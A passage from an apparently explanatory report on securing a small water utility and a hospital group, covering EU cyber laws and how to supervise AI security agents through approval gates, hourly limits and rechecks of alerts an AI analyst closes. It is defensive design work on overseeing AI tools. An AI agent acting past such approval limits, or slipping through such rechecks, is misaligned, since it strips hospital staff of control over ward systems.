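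Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The NIS2 directive requires energy companies, water suppliers and hospitals to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to give an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. It mostly exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including a component list, and most of its duties are due to start in December 2027. Both laws cover AI tools as software, but neither has the AI Act's specific duty to guard against poisoned training data.

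### A small water utility

A hypothetical American utility serves 4,000 people and has two operators and a part-time technician. It should first take its PLC off the internet and fit a float switch to the tank. A defensive agent makes little sense here because nobody would be awake to supervise it at night. If the utility wants a detector, it can run one inside the plant that only raises alarms. It won't need to buy a data diode if it sends no data out of the plant.

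The remaining safeguards need more time than money. Reading the tank gauge takes 15 minutes a week, or 13 hours a year. Two half-day drills in manual operation take two people 16 hours in total, and updates take an hour a month, or 12 hours a year. Together that is 41 hours, about a week's work. The detector may take more time than that. Investigating two false alarms a week, at half an hour each, would take 52 hours a year. If the utility doesn't have time for both the detector and these safeguards, the gauge readings and drills seem the better choice, since they also help when a pump breaks down for ordinary reasons.

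Free security tools still require skilled staff to install them and interpret their output. One example is Malcolm, a program for analysing plant network traffic, which CISA offers in its zero-trust guide. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026) brought that guide to water utilities the day after its publication. Several small utilities could share an engineer to run Malcolm, but an attacker who took over the engineer's account could then get into all of them.

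### A large hospital group

By contrast, a group of ten hospitals with its own security operations centre (SOC) has the staff for an AI analyst and perhaps an agent. But it cannot put its clinical systems behind a one-way path, because doctors send orders to the laboratory and need the results back. The group therefore has to rely more on permissions and fixed rules.

A hospital could let its AI security agent isolate office computers automatically, up to an hourly limit, but require approval before it isolates computers on the wards. Only a person who has spoken to the ward could disconnect infusion pumps, patient monitors or the health-record server. This would give an intruder on one of those machines more time, though extra monitoring would partly make up for it.

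Staff could recheck a random tenth of the alerts that the AI analyst closes, to catch attacks it has wrongly dismissed. If it closes 90 alerts a day and each check takes eight minutes, this takes about 440 hours a year, or a quarter of a full-time job, and finds only about one in ten of the wrongly closed alerts. Staff would probably make better use of those hours by reviewing every alert about the most important machines, however the AI analyst classified it.

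A hospital group should send updates to one hospital first, preferably on a weekday morning when technicians are on site. If a group of ten hospitals had been able to do this with CrowdStrike's faulty file, nine could have kept their computers running. The tenth would still have needed paper records and staff who had practised using them.
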